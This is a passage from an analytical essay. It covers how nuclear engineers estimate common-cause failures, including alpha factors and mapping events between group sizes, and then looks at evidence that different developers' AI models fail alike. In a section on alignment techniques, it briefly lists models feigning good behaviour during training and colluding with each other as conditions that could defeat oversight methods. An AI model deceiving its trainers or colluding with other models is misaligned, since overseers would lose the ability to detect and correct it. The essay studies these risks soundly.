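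The method's developers also have reservations, because they had to combine very different types of equipment to get enough events for each cause. In their 2026 paper, Ma and colleagues prefer alpha factors with priors specific to each type of component. The next American update, which will cover 2011 to 2025, will use those.

### Judgement and the choice of data

All these estimates depend on how analysts read the original reports. In the United States, two analysts review each event, a risk specialist then checks the results for consistency, and outside experts, usually from industry, do a final review. Even so, Ma and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that analysts could interpret the same event differently.

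Analysts' judgements about individual events matter more when there are few events. The estimate for diesel generators that fail to start is based on a single double failure, to which analysts gave full weight. With the prior, this gives an α₂ of 0.0087. If the analysts had been only half sure that the two generators failed from the same cause, α₂ would have been 0.0057, about a third lower. Even with full weight, the 90% interval runs from about 0.001 to 0.023, and it doesn't include any uncertainty about their judgement.

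When Ma and colleagues reviewed the American method, they found mistakes that had nothing to do with judgement. Several official reports had printed one version of the prior while the software was using an older one. They also could not reproduce a curve that an earlier paper had fitted to the data on complete failures. The outdated prior made little difference in the pump example, giving 0.0162 where the newer version would have given 0.0161. But such errors were hard for outsiders to find because nobody had published the full procedure for deriving the priors.

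Analysts also have to decide how far back their data should go. As common-cause failures became less frequent, analysts moved the American database's starting date from 1980 to 1985, then 1991, then 1997. They now use a moving 15-year window. For the pumps in the worked example, α₂ was 0.0162 with data from 1997–2015 and 0.0107 with data from 2006–2020, although the prior also changed.

Discarding old data makes sense if plants have improved, but a fall in the number of common-cause failures isn't enough to justify it, because an alpha factor is a ratio. If independent failures became rarer at the same rate, the ratio would stay the same, and keeping the old data would make the estimate more precise. The window also excludes the severe events that are hardest to replace. In the ICDE's data on batteries, for example, every severe event happened before 1999. The problem will get worse with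 the next American update, since there were 78 common-cause events from 2007 to 2011 and only 57 in the following nine years.

Pooling data from more plants would help only if the plants are similar. Suppose half of the groups in a pool fail completely once in 400 group-years and the other half once in 4,000. The pooled rate is about once in 730 group-years, which is just over half the true rate for the first half and more than five times the true rate for the second. Adding more plants in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong for both halves.

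The Nordic data book shows how hard it is to find the right groups. Its first edition, from 2016, divided centrifugal pumps by whether they handle clean or raw water. The second, from 2021, divided them by whether they run regularly or stand by for emergencies, so nobody can compare the pump estimates in the two editions. For other equipment, the amount of data had doubled and some estimates changed substantially. Estimates for check valves fell by 50 to 70%. Most of those for motor-operated valves halved, but one rose by 50%.

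The ICDE has tried out its data on diesel generators and centrifugal pumps. Chatri and colleagues report that some of the data sets were significantly inhomogeneous, meaning that failure rates differed between groups by more than chance would explain. Differences in design, maintenance and national reporting rules could contribute. The analysts also had to discard some events and populations that did not apply to the plant being modelled. For instance, a failure may fall outside the pump's boundary as defined in the risk model.

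An alpha factor from one database and a total failure rate from another may be based on different definitions of failure. If the first database includes many minor faults as single failures and the second leaves them out, multiplying the alpha factor by the total rate will make shared failures look rarer than they are.

The ICDE's estimates for diesel generators and pumps were nonetheless similar to published ones. This is only mildly reassuring about the calculations, because one of the two published sources, the Nordic data book, takes its data from the ICDE.

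## How events are rescaled between systems with different redundancy

An alpha factor applies to groups of one size, but pooled events come from plants with two, three, four or more of the same component. To estimate the risk for a plant with two pumps, analysts restate events from groups of other sizes as they would have appeared in a group of two, because using only data from other two-pump plants would discard much of the pool. Restating events for a smaller group is called mapping down and mostly involves counting. Restating them for a larger group, called mapping up, requires an assumption about components the original group did not have, and different assumptions can change the estimated risk a hundredfold.

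### Why the counts cannot simply be added

The NRC's 1998 guidelines on modelling common-cause failures use single failures to illustrate the problem. Suppose that systems with four components have had 40 single failures, systems with three have had 30, and systems with two have had 20. A four-component system has twice as many components that can fail as a two-component system, so if the four-component systems had only two components each, we would expect 20 single failures from them instead of 40. The 30 failures in three-component systems also become 20, so the right total for a two-component system is 60 rather than the raw sum of 90.

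In general, analysts multiply the number of independent failures by the new group size and divide by the old one. In the American pump data from the previous section, for example, the 442.91 independent failures for groups of two become 664.36 for groups of three.

The correction matters because single failures make up most of the denominator of an alpha factor. If there were also three double failures, α₂ would be 3/63 (4.8%) with the corrected count and 3/93 (3.2%) with the uncorrected one. Adding the counts without rescaling them would make shared failures look a third less common than they are.

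American analysts can't apply the rule exactly, because their data source for independent failures doesn't record group size. Ma and colleagues explained in 2021 that the software instead uses the average size of the groups that had common-cause failures, which usually differs from the average size of all groups. The software's average is probably too large, since a larger group has more chances for two of its components to fail. If there are 600 independent failures and the true average size is three but the software uses four, it will estimate 300 independent failures for a two-component system instead of 400, and α₂ will be about a third too high. The ICDE's records avoid this problem because they list the size of each observed population alongside its independent failures.

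### Mapping down

Suppose a plant has four pumps, and a shared cause disables pumps A and B but not C and D. A plant with only two of these pumps could have had any of six pairs: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD or CD. The shared cause would have disabled both pumps in one of these pairs, one pump in four of them, and neither pump in the last. When rescaled to a two-pump plant, the event therefore counts as one-sixth of a double failure and four-sixths of a single failure. The remaining sixth is not counted, because a plant with only pumps C and D would have had no failure to report.

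The same counting works for any number of failures in the group of four.

| Pumps that failed, out of four | Neither of two fails | One of two fails | Both of two fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For other group sizes, write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. If k components failed in a group of m, the probability that exactly j would have failed in a group of n is

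C(k, j) × C(m − k, n − j) / C(m, n)

The denominator is the number of smaller groups we could form, and the numerator is the number of those with exactly j failed components. For example, Ma and colleagues listed a 2014 American event in which two of five valve actuators failed to operate. Five actuators make ten pairs, of which one contains both failed actuators and six contain exactly one, so for a group of two this event counts as 0.1 of a double failure and 0.6 of a single failure.

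Mapping a whole record changes the alpha factors in ways that are hard to guess. If groups of four pumps have had 100 single, 6 double, 2 triple and 2 quadruple failures, mapping these 110 events down to groups of two gives 55 single and 4 double failures, and the other 51 drop out of the record. The estimate of α₂ is 4/59, or 6.8%. In the original record, 5.5% of events disabled exactly two pumps and 9.1% disabled at least two, so neither percentage can be used as α₂ for groups of two.

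This rescaling assumes that every pair of components is equally likely to fail together, but analysts don't need to know how often pumps fail or how strongly the shared cause affected them. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, list this symmetry among the limitations of models like the alpha-factor model. Mosleh proposed the alpha-factor model with a colleague in 1987 and co-wrote the 1998 guidelines.

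Their paper describes a hypothetical plant with three pumps. Pumps 1 and 2 have the same maintenance staff and location, and their probability of a shared failure is 3.9% of a single pump's failure probability. The figure is 0.1% for pumps 1 and 3, which have the same installation procedure, and zero for pumps 2 and 3, which have none of these in common. If an analyst mapped this plant's failures down to a group of two, every pair would get the average, 1.3%. That is a third of the right figure for pumps 1 and 2 and more than ten times the right figure for pumps 1 and 3.

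Mapping down also assumes that shared causes arise equally often in large and small groups. This seems safe for debris in a water intake but is less safe for maintenance errors, since four pumps need more maintenance than two and give technicians more chances to start making the same mistake.

### Why mapping up needs an assumption

Now suppose that a plant has only two pumps, both fail from a shared cause, and an analyst wants to use this event for a plant with four. The record contains nothing about how two more pumps would have fared. (An analyst who found the same flaw at two AI developers and wanted to know how many of five had it would be in a similar position.)

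How the analyst rescales an event depends on its type. Independent failures need only the scaling rule above. A lethal shock, at the other extreme, is an event whose cause is certain to make every member of the group fail, whatever the group's size. If the failure of both pumps was a lethal shock, all four pumps in the larger plant would have failed.

Most common-cause failures are non-lethal shocks, which lie between these extremes. For these, analysts use the binomial failure rate model, which assumes that a shock reaches every component in the group and that each then fails independently with probability ρ (rho). To rescale a double failure from a group of two pumps to a group of four, the analyst imagines two more pumps exposed to the same shock. The probability that both added pumps fail is ρ², that exactly one fails is 2ρ(1 − ρ), and that neither fails is (1 − ρ)². The table shows how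 the double failure would count in the group of four.

| | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | Lethal shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four fail | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Exactly three fail | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Exactly two fail | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0 |

Suppose plants with two pumps have had 98 independent failures and two double failures. When these counts are rescaled to a group of four pumps, the independent failures become 196. From the same data, the estimated share of events that disable all four pumps is about 0.01% if ρ is 0.1, 0.25% if ρ is 0.5, and 1% if both double failures were lethal shocks.

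Analysts also struggle to tell from a record whether a shock was lethal. When every component fails, the shock may have been certain to disable them all (lethal) or only likely to (non-lethal). Analysts rarely code a shock as lethal, and Ma and colleagues found only three such events in the American data from 1997 to 2015. In 2001, a design fault left four drain valves unable to close, and in 2007, four valves in an emergency cooling system opened when they should not have. Analysts coded both events as non-lethal. Mapping either event up to a group of eight with ρ at 0.5 would give a weight of only one-sixteenth to all eight valves failing, whereas the weight would be one if analysts had coded the event as lethal.

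### Failures that a smaller group would not have shown

The table above leaves out shocks that would have disabled only pumps C and D, because a plant with only pumps A and B will never record them. Analysts need to add these unseen events when they estimate how many double failures a group of four pumps would have had, and there are two published formulas for doing so.

Let s be the number of single failures caused by shocks in groups of two, and d the number of double failures. The NRC's manuals give the number of double failures in groups of four as

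(5/2) ρ(1 − ρ) s + (1 − ρ)² d

Ma and colleagues argue that this is an error and that the correct formula is

(12/5) ρ(1 − ρ) s + (6/5)(1 − ρ)² d

They reason that a group of four contains six pairs, and that the failure of any of five of these pairs would be at least partly visible at the smaller plant. The model assumes all six pairs are equally likely to fail, so analysts should multiply the visible total by 6/5.

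The derivation is sound, but the older formula is not really wrong. If there are N shocks, the model predicts that groups of two will have 2Nρ(1 − ρ) single failures and Nρ² double failures. Substituting these into either formula gives 6Nρ²(1 − ρ)², the number of double failures the model predicts for groups of four. The formulas differ only in how they attribute the unseen events, which the older one assigns entirely to single failures and the newer one spreads across single and double failures. The two versions of the NRC's table differ in nine other places, and they also agree on average in each of those.

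The two formulas give different results for individual events. At ρ = 0.1, a single failure counts as 0.225 of a double failure under the older formula and 0.216 under the newer one. A double failure counts as 0.81 under the older one and 0.972 under the newer one. The newer formula is correct in the main text of the report by Ma and colleagues, but the appendix that derives it misprints (1 − ρ) as (1 − ρ)² in the first term.

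Both formulas rely on s, which American analysts usually can't observe, and this problem matters much more than the choice between the formulas. When one pump of a pair fails, the cause may have been a shock that the other pump happened to survive, but analysts mostly classify such failures as independent. If they classify all of them that way, s is zero, and under the model the older formula gives only a sixth of the double failures that groups of four would have. The newer formula gives a fifth. Both give half of the triple failures and all of the quadruple ones. O'Connor and Mosleh mention this ambiguity about single failures as another limitation.

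For example, suppose a pair of pumps has one single failure and ρ is 0.5. If analysts classify the failure as independent, it counts as two single failures in a group of four. If they classify it as a shock and use the newer formula, it counts as 0.5 single failures, 0.6 double failures and 0.25 triple failures.

### Estimating rho

Everything about mapping up therefore depends on ρ, the chance that a shock disables any one component. The NRC's coding manual estimates it by looking at the companions of each failed component, meaning the other members of its group. The estimate is the fraction of those companions that also failed. If fᵢ is the weight on exactly i failures in a group of m, then

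ρ = Σ i(i − 1)fᵢ / [(m − 1) Σ i fᵢ]

Suppose groups of three pumps have had nine double failures and one triple failure, so 21 pumps failed. Each failed pump had two companions, which makes 42 companions, counting a pump once for each other failed pump in its group. Of these companions, 24 also failed, so the estimate of ρ is 24/42, or 0.57.

This estimate is too high unless the data include the single failures that shocks caused. If analysts only count an event when at least two components failed, then every failed component in the data is guaranteed to have at least one failed companion. In an appendix to their 2021 report, Ma and colleagues show that the formula then yields not ρ but

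ρ / [1 − (1 − ρ)ᵐ⁻¹]

In the example, this equals 0.57 when ρ is 0.25. The true value is less than half of what the manual's formula would suggest.

In a group of two, the expression becomes ρ/ρ, which is always 1, so groups of two provide no information about ρ. Every common-cause event in these groups involves two failures out of two, whether shocks disable nearly everything they reach or almost nothing. Analysts need larger groups to distinguish these cases. If larger groups have had only double failures, the corrected estimate of ρ is zero, which would rule out any larger failure based on only a few events.

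Ma and colleagues propose two ways to make the correction. One fits a single value of ρ to the data from groups of all sizes, and the other estimates ρ separately for each size. They had done only preliminary tests with pump data and had not decided whether to adopt either method. They also had not worked out how to express the uncertainty in ρ, which is a significant omission because ρ strongly affects the results.

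### The cap on rho

The NRC's manual also sets a maximum for ρ, and this maximum often determines the result. The 1998 guidelines suggest using a separate ρ for each event. For a double failure in a group of two, the manual's formula gives 1, so the analyst will use the maximum as the estimate instead.

The cap was originally 0.85, based on observed trends and empirical studies. It has been 0.50 since the NRC's 2003 update, although the coding manual published in 2007 still gives the old value. Ma and colleagues report that the cap was changed because the update's analysis found 0.85 to be very conservative, meaning that it exaggerated the risk of large shared failures.

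The change has a larger effect when analysts map events to larger groups. When they map a double failure in a pair to a group of four, the weight on all four failing falls from 0.72 to 0.25. For a group of eight, the weight on all eight failing falls from 0.38 to 0.016, a factor of 24.

The generic priors follow a similar pattern. The table gives the average share of failure events that disable the whole group, with figures from Ma and colleagues' 2018 conference paper.

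| Group size | 1998 guidelines | 2003 update | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7% | 3.1% | 1.5 times |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.72% | 3.6 times |
| 4 | 1.9% | 0.37% | 5 times |
| 6 | 1.2% | 0.062% | 20 times |
| 8 | 0.91% | 0.014% | 66 times |

The lower cap can't explain the whole reduction. The 1998 figures use data from 1980 to 1995, while the later ones use data from 1985 to 2003, when failures were less common. Analysts may also have changed other parts of the procedure. But newer data alone would not obviously reduce the estimate for groups of eight so much more than the estimate for pairs. Estimates for groups of eight depend heavily on ρ, while estimates for pairs don't depend on it at all because analysts only map events down to them. I therefore trust the figures for small groups considerably more than those for large groups.

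### Objections to mapping up

The binomial model uses the same ρ for every shock, at best an average, although real causes differ greatly in strength. Suppose a pool contains 100 weak shocks with a ρ of 0.1 and 100 strong ones with a ρ of 0.9. Pairs of pumps exposed to these shocks would have 36 single and 82 double failures on average. In groups of four, all the pumps would fail about 66 times, almost always because of a strong shock. If analysts could recognise all the single failures, the manual's formula would give a ρ of 0.82, and mapping up the 82 double failures would predict 55 quadruple failures. If ρ were capped at 0.50, the prediction would be only 21.

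In this example the old cap of 0.85 would have done no harm, while the new one leads to a serious underestimate. A lower cap is therefore not necessarily more accurate, though the example does not show that 0.85 is better for real data. In a simulation study of sparse data from different plants, Kelly and Hemphill found that estimators based on the binomial model performed best when common-cause failures were extremely rare, but can underestimate the true probabilities when failures depart from the model.

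The most persistent critic of mapping is the reliability researcher Jussi Vaurio, whose 1999 article Ma and colleagues cite for doubts about mapping up. In *Is mapping a part of common cause failure quantification?* (2006), he developed rules for mapping up failure rates and alpha factors without assuming a binomial model. The rules use observed alpha factors to estimate how the rate of complete failures changes with group size. He also concluded that the requirements for consistency are severe and restrict the values the parameters can take. *Consistent mapping of common cause failure rates and alpha factors* (2007) covered much of the same material, illustrated the rules with numerical studies and gave a procedure for estimating failure rates from incomplete or vague information.

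Consistent rescaling is difficult. An event mapped from two pumps up to four and then back down to two should come out unchanged, but it may not. With the newer formula and a ρ of 0.5, one double failure in a group of two becomes 0.3 of a double failure, 0.5 of a triple failure and 0.25 of a quadruple failure in a group of four. Mapping these back down gives 0.55 of a double failure and 0.45 of a single failure, instead of the original double failure.

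The round trip works only if the original data contain single and double failures in the proportion the model predicts. At a ρ of 0.5, that proportion is two single failures from shocks for every double failure. If the data start with two such single failures and one double failure, the calculation returns exactly those numbers. A database that classifies most single failures as independent will rarely match the predicted proportion.

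When American analysts derive the generic priors, they now map only partial failures, in which some components survived. For complete failures, they instead fit a curve to the probability of losing the whole group at each group size. Ma and colleagues think the analysts probably made this change out of concern that mapping would add too many complete failures that never happened.

When analysts divide the data by cause, many group sizes have no complete failures, which leaves few points for fitting the curve. For environmental causes, the fitted curve gave negative probabilities for larger groups. The method also treats lethal and non-lethal shocks alike, but this probably makes little difference because the data include only three lethal events.

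Ma and colleagues nonetheless defend mapping as a reasonable way to use scarce data. They point out that many experts in the United States and Europe reviewed the 1988 report that introduced it, and that the NRC's studies have used it since. This is a fair defence of mapping down but a weaker one of mapping up, because expert review and long use can't show what would have happened to pumps that a plant never had.

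They do accept that mapping adds uncertainty, and recommend surveying the alternatives and testing how much the choice of method affects the results. A simple test would be to calculate each estimate with several values of ρ. The estimates would be identical for a group of two, and for a group of eight their spread would show how much they depend on the assumed value of ρ.

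## Evidence that different developers' AI systems fail in the same way

The nuclear calculations start from decades of recorded events, but AI developers have no such pool. The evidence that their systems fail alike comes mostly from experiments in which researchers give several systems the same tasks and count how often they fail together. Software engineers ran a well-known experiment of this kind long before language models existed, and it is still useful because they could trace shared failures to particular mistakes.

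### Programs from separate teams

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system accepts the answer that most of the programs give. This works well only if the teams make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment that tested whether they do. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. After each version had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

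Each version was very reliable on its own. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But at least two versions failed on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On each of two tests, eight versions failed.

In their tables, a version failed 702 times on average and a pair of versions failed together 13 times, so about 2% of one version's failures coincided with a failure of any given other version. That is close to the figure for motor-driven pumps that fail to start in American nuclear plants. If the versions had failed independently, an average pair would have failed together only 0.4 times. Pairs from different universities failed together a little less often than pairs from the same university, about 11 times on average compared with 15.

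About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four students, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true once a computer rounds the numbers. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but only eight tests made more than one of them fail. In another case, students overlooked one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. One program failed 231 times as a result and another failed 37 times, always on tests that the first one also failed. Only the second mistake made one program nearly useless as a check on the other.

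Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming made several of the same mistakes as others, which weakens the possible objection that professionals would have done better than students. A more serious limitation is that the longest program had about a thousand lines, so the experiment can't show how often large systems share faults.

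### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already offered an explanation that requires no contact between the teams. Some inputs are harder than others, and a hard input is hard for everyone. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, write θ(x) for the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Two separately written programs both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that the programs receive gives

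P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice two programs will fail together more often than independence predicts, even if their developers have never met.

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing techniques. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. With methods A and B, the formula becomes

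P(both fail) = (mean of θ for A) × (mean of θ for B) + covariance of the two

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program written with method A fails | 1% | 19% | 10% |
| A program written with method B fails | 19% | 1% | 10% |
| Two method-A programs both fail | 0.01% | 3.61% | 1.81% |
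| One program of each kind both fail | 0.19% | 0.19% | 0.19% |

If failures were independent, the failure rate in the last two rows would be 1%. The actual rate is nearly twice that for two teams using method A, and one fifth of that for two teams using different methods. The second result requires methods with opposite weaknesses, and Popov and Littlewood think such negative covariance is unlikely in practice. They also describe the original model as mainly conceptual, because it is hard to estimate the difficulty of every input.

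Testing can reduce diversity too. If two teams run the same tests and fix every fault they find, their programs will improve, but the remaining faults will all be ones those tests missed. The same may be true of AI developers who evaluate their models on the same public benchmarks.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI systems instead of students. They used five coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, with 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of these programs then passed all of a further million tests. At least two programs failed on the same test in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

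The paper's results for groups of three programs imply that 18 of the agents' 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. On average, about 15% of one program's failures therefore coincided with a failure of any given other program, compared with 2% for the students. The agents look less alike than the students when shared failures are compared with the expected number, at 3.7 times that number rather than the students' ten, but this measure counts a test once whether two programs fail on it or twenty.

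The main cause was that many programs calculated the circle passing through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. These two circles can differ. Using different agents gave limited protection against shared failures. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same agent failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different agents.

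Ron and colleagues nonetheless consider N-version programming with agents worthwhile, because a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times on its own. Voting helped much less with the shared failures. A randomly chosen program had a 38% chance of failing on the 419 inputs, and a randomly chosen group of three had a 31% chance.

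The 15% figure depends heavily on one mistake in one specification. A broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), tested twelve models on 224 short programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. The share was below 30% when all the programs came from one model, so using different models helps. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request.

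The two experiments with the missile program also show how hard it is to assign a cause to shared failures. Comparisons of angles caused such failures in 1986 and again in 2026. Knight and Leveson blamed the programmers' poor grasp of numerical analysis, while Ron and colleagues blamed an ambiguity in the specification. If the specification is at fault, hiring better programmers may not prevent these failures.

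### Wrong answers from language models

Researchers have far more data on question answering than on programming, because leaderboards publish each model's answer to thousands of questions. The table combines results from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), and *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*.

| Test | Models | What the researchers measured | Observed | Comparison |
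|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard, 14,042 questions | 71 | Two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 33% if they picked wrong answers at random |
| Hugging Face leaderboard, 12,032 questions | 349 | The same | 42% | 13% if they picked wrong answers at random |
| Language inference, 1,000 items | 9 | All models are wrong | 5.1% | Under 0.1% if errors were independent |
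| Mathematics, 330 questions | 67 | All models are wrong | 5.2% | About 2% predicted from the correlations between pairs |

The leaderboard figures matter to anyone who compares two models' answers to catch errors, since a comparison can't reveal an error that both models make. However, the agreement is less unusual than the random baseline suggests, because exam writers include tempting wrong answers, and two people working independently would often choose the same one.

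Some apparent shared errors come from faulty tests or grading. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models tested got the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions wrong, and in some cases they agreed with each other because the test was flawed. The mathematics study's first grading program misread the answers of wordy models and put one model's accuracy off by 26 percentage points. An AI incident pool would need to guard against the same problem, because a faulty test used by ten developers will produce ten matching reports.

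*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also uses a regression to estimate which characteristics of a pair of models predict agreement on wrong answers. On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer is associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement, and a shared base architecture with 7.6 points more. On the Helm data, a shared developer is associated with only 2.2 points more, while two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 13 points more often. The regression covers models available by mid-2025, and developers have since replaced most of the leading ones. If the association with accuracy persists, newer, more accurate models will agree on wrong answers more often.

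*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found the same trend among 130 models with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two good models will agree often simply by both being right. If c is the observed rate of agreement and e is the rate expected from unrelated models of the same accuracy, the similarity is

(c − e) / (1 − e)

For two models that are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options, e is 0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 0.65. If they agree on 80% of the questions, their similarity is 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer. The researchers compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, so the trend does not come from companies releasing several versions of one model. Harder questions explained little of the trend, which was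 stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

Models also tend to grade similar models more generously. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher marks even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. These are correlations, though, and nobody has yet made a model less similar to its judge without also changing its abilities.

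### From pairs to larger groups

Kohli converts pairwise correlations into an effective number of independent votes. For k models with an average correlation of r between their errors, the number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine models from seven families, with an average correlation (r) of 0.391, are equivalent to about 2.2 independent models (9 / 4.128). Adding more models would help little, because at that correlation the equivalent number cannot exceed 1/r, or about 2.6. The majority vote of all nine was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model. If the models had voted independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time.

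The task probably makes the overlap look larger than it would be on factual questions. Kohli asked models whether one sentence follows from another and counted an answer as wrong if most of 100 human annotators disagreed with it. A third of the items came from those the annotators disagreed on most, so some "errors" are defensible minority opinions.

The mathematics study raises a difficulty also found in the nuclear method of mapping up. Its 5.2% figure is more than twice what the correlations between pairs of models predict, and the study includes a proof that pairwise correlations can't determine how often all the models fail. To see why, suppose there are four equally common types of question and three models.

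| Question type | Who fails in world 1 | Who fails in world 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | Nobody |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both worlds, each model fails on half of the questions and each pair fails together on a quarter, so an analyst who compared the models two at a time would see no difference between the worlds. But all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions in world 1 and on none in world 2. A pool that recorded only whether pairs of developers had the same weakness would miss this difference. The 5.2% is uncertain because it comes from 17 questions, and its 95% confidence interval is 3.0% to 8.1%.

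Choosing a second model from a different family may help less than the lower correlation suggests. If two models are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models are each wrong 20% of the time, reducing the correlation between their errors (r) from 0.36 to 0.26 by using a more distant model lowers the chance that both are wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. But if the more distant model is wrong 25% of the time, the chance is 9.5%, which removes nearly all the benefit.

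*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* tested 15 models with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to tell whether it treats a claim as true. The correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. With one type of probe, the share of false claims that both models accepted was also lower for cross-family pairs (8.9%, compared with 9.8%), but with another type it was higher (8.9%, compared with 8.4%). A buyer who wants a second opinion should therefore consider the second model's accuracy as well as its developer.

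### What the developers have in common

These measurements show how much models overlap but not why. AI developers have many possible coupling factors.

| Coupling factor | How one cause could reach several developers |
|---|---|
| Training data | Several models learn the same false claim from public text |
| Data suppliers | One contractor's raters reward the same bad habit for several clients |
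| Training methods | Developers use the same reward technique, which has the same flaw |
| Distillation and base models | One developer trains on another's model or its outputs and inherits a weakness |
| Staff and published research | Researchers who change employers bring a flawed method with them |
| Tools and safety filters | Products from several developers depend on the same faulty component |
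| Cloud and network providers | An outage makes several developers' services unavailable |

The evidence is strongest for shared base models, because of the 7.6-point association with architecture. An especially suggestive pair on the Helm leaderboard is Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company had publicly stated a direct relationship between the models. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether one model derives from the other, both derive from something else, or the leaderboard has an error, but the people running an incident pool could ask the companies.

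Failures at network providers are easier to observe than flawed behavior learned from a common data supplier, because customers notice an outage at once, while the flawed behavior could go unnoticed for months. In November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for many other companies, interrupted access to both ChatGPT and Claude. A customer who kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both.

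*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* proposes a way to combine such factors. If each shared component c causes both systems to miss a fault with probability γ꜀, and the components act independently, the probability that at least one does so is one minus the product of all the (1 − γ꜀) terms. Three components at 1% each give 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. These probabilities are hard to find. The paper's worked case relies on a declared assumption, not a measurement, that 90% of the misses of an auditor from the same model family come from common causes.

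The paper also acknowledges that systems with no components in common can still miss the same hard cases, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts. A list of coupling factors will therefore explain only some of the overlap. A regulator who relied on such a list could make developers use different suppliers and wrongly expect their errors to become independent.

### Weaknesses that alignment techniques share

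Training methods deserve particular attention because several developers use similar ones to make their models safe. Dung and Mai examined seven alignment techniques, some in wide use and some only proposed, and judged which of seven conditions could make each one fail:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards outputs that people rate highly.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces some or all of the human raters with a model.
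- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable model on the judgements of a less capable supervisor.
- In debate, two models argue before a human judge.
- Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker models and then trains a stronger model on the result.

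| Condition | Techniques that it could defeat |
|---|---|
| Models generalise from safety training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Fine-tuning on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
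| Models learn early to feign good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| Models collude with each other | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Developers won't pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |

The table leaves out three combinations that Dung and Mai marked as unclear. RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation take the fewest resources to adopt, but all three could fail under five of the seven conditions. Dung and Mai attribute this to the standard sequence of training steps that all three use. Debate and representation engineering share only one of the conditions, dangerous generalisation, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them.

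The analysis is a useful list of hypotheses, but we can't derive a probability of joint failure from it. Two techniques may be vulnerable to the same condition and still fail at different times, as the programs with the cosine mistake did. The entries are also the judgements of two researchers, who call them exploratory, and some are inconsistent. Their table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. If two experts can't always classify one technique consistently, the people running an incident pool should expect more disagreement among analysts from competing companies.

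### From the laboratory to deployment

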